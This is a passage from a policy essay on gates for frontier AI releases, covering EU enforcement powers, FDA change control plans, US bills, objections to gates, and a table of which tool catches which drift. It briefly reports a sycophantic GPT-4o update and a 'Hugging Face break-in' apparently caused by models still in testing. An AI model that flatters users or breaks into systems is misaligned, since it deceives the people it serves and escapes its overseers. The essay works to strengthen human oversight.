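The European Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand information from developers, order them to restrict or recall a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them or what it will accept as a material change.

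### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has a different solution for medical devices that contain AI. Since December 2022 a manufacturer has been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Any other significant change needs a new application.

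Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and flags 94 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it for new scanners as long as it still flags at least 90 per cent. A version that scores 92 can be released, and then one that scores 91. If the next version scores 89, it can't be released, even though it is only two points worse than the version before.

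Congress also dealt with the chain of comparisons that led to DePuy's hip implant. Another company seeking to show equivalence to a device with such a plan may compare its device only with the version the FDA originally cleared, not with later versions made under the plan.

An AI developer could use the same method for routine updates, or for giving agents access to more systems, up to an agreed limit. It would work less well for a new frontier model, whose abilities may surprise the people who trained it. Such a plan also catches only the problems its tests measure. It would probably have allowed OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, because none of the company's launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

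### Bills before Congress

No US federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Three proposals before Congress at the start of December 2026 would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe important differences among the bills.

- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased.
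- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block a model but would set no binding federal safety standards.
- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the models responsible were still in testing. Evaluators inside a company might have noticed something in May or June. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If compute in the largest training runs kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, four to five times a year, those runs would use 8 to 11 times as much by then.

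### Objections to gates

Executives might treat safety reviews the way developers treat permission prompts, clicking through them without much thought. Mundy warns of signatories who see their role as "a bureaucratic exercise", and adds that people bypass a slow process. The best remedy is to have few gates and test them. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among ordinary prompts to see whether people would notice. A company could likewise occasionally submit a flawed proposal to its safety review and record whether the reviewers caught it. Industrial plants also need a quick procedure for emergencies at night, followed by a full review as soon as possible, and AI companies would need the same.

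Companies can also rewrite the trigger when they get close to it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two executives normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Companies need some freedom to revise their rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. If each change applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, a company could still revise its rules, but nobody could loosen one to get a finished model approved.

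The most serious objection concerns rivals. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops and others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A law that covers every developer in a market would answer this objection for domestic rivals but not foreign ones. OpenAI now calls for something similar in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, with public bodies that evaluate models before release and collective action among developers on the pace of development.

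Rivals don't always take advantage of a pause, either. On 30 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being because of safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One case doesn't prove that restraint spreads, and a gate that delays a company by 11 days is much easier to defend than an open-ended pause, the kind Anthropic gave up.

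### Which gate stops which drift

These tools interrupt different kinds of drift. They appear below in order of how much they are likely to help against it.

| Tool | Drift it can interrupt | Drift it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Trials that become permanent, and questions nobody raises | Practices that are already too costly to stop |
| Review of changes against a fixed baseline or an approved range | Standards and permissions that loosen step by step | Changes that nobody recognises as changes |
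| Review between stages, with a safety case | Separate changes that combine badly, and warnings scattered among teams | Gradual changes after a model has passed |
| Government approval before release | Companies that follow one another to weaker safeguards | Anything that happens in training or staff use |
| Capability thresholds | A much stronger model that staff treat like the last one | Growing freedom for the same model |
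| Authority to halt | None by itself, though it limits the damage | Any drift that doesn't set off an alarm |

Expiry dates come first because they force a decision even when nobody has noticed a problem. A company should therefore apply them automatically, for example by making every new permission for an AI agent lapse after 90 days. If a manager has to remember to set the date, the practices that nobody thought about won't have one.

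The authority to halt comes last, but the other gates depend on it. Letting a permission expire makes no difference if the agents keep running and nobody on duty is allowed to stop them.

A company's internal gates would do little about the scale of AI spending, because a review date doesn't make a signed 15-year lease lapse. The company would have to negotiate a break clause before signing, and the landlord would charge for it.
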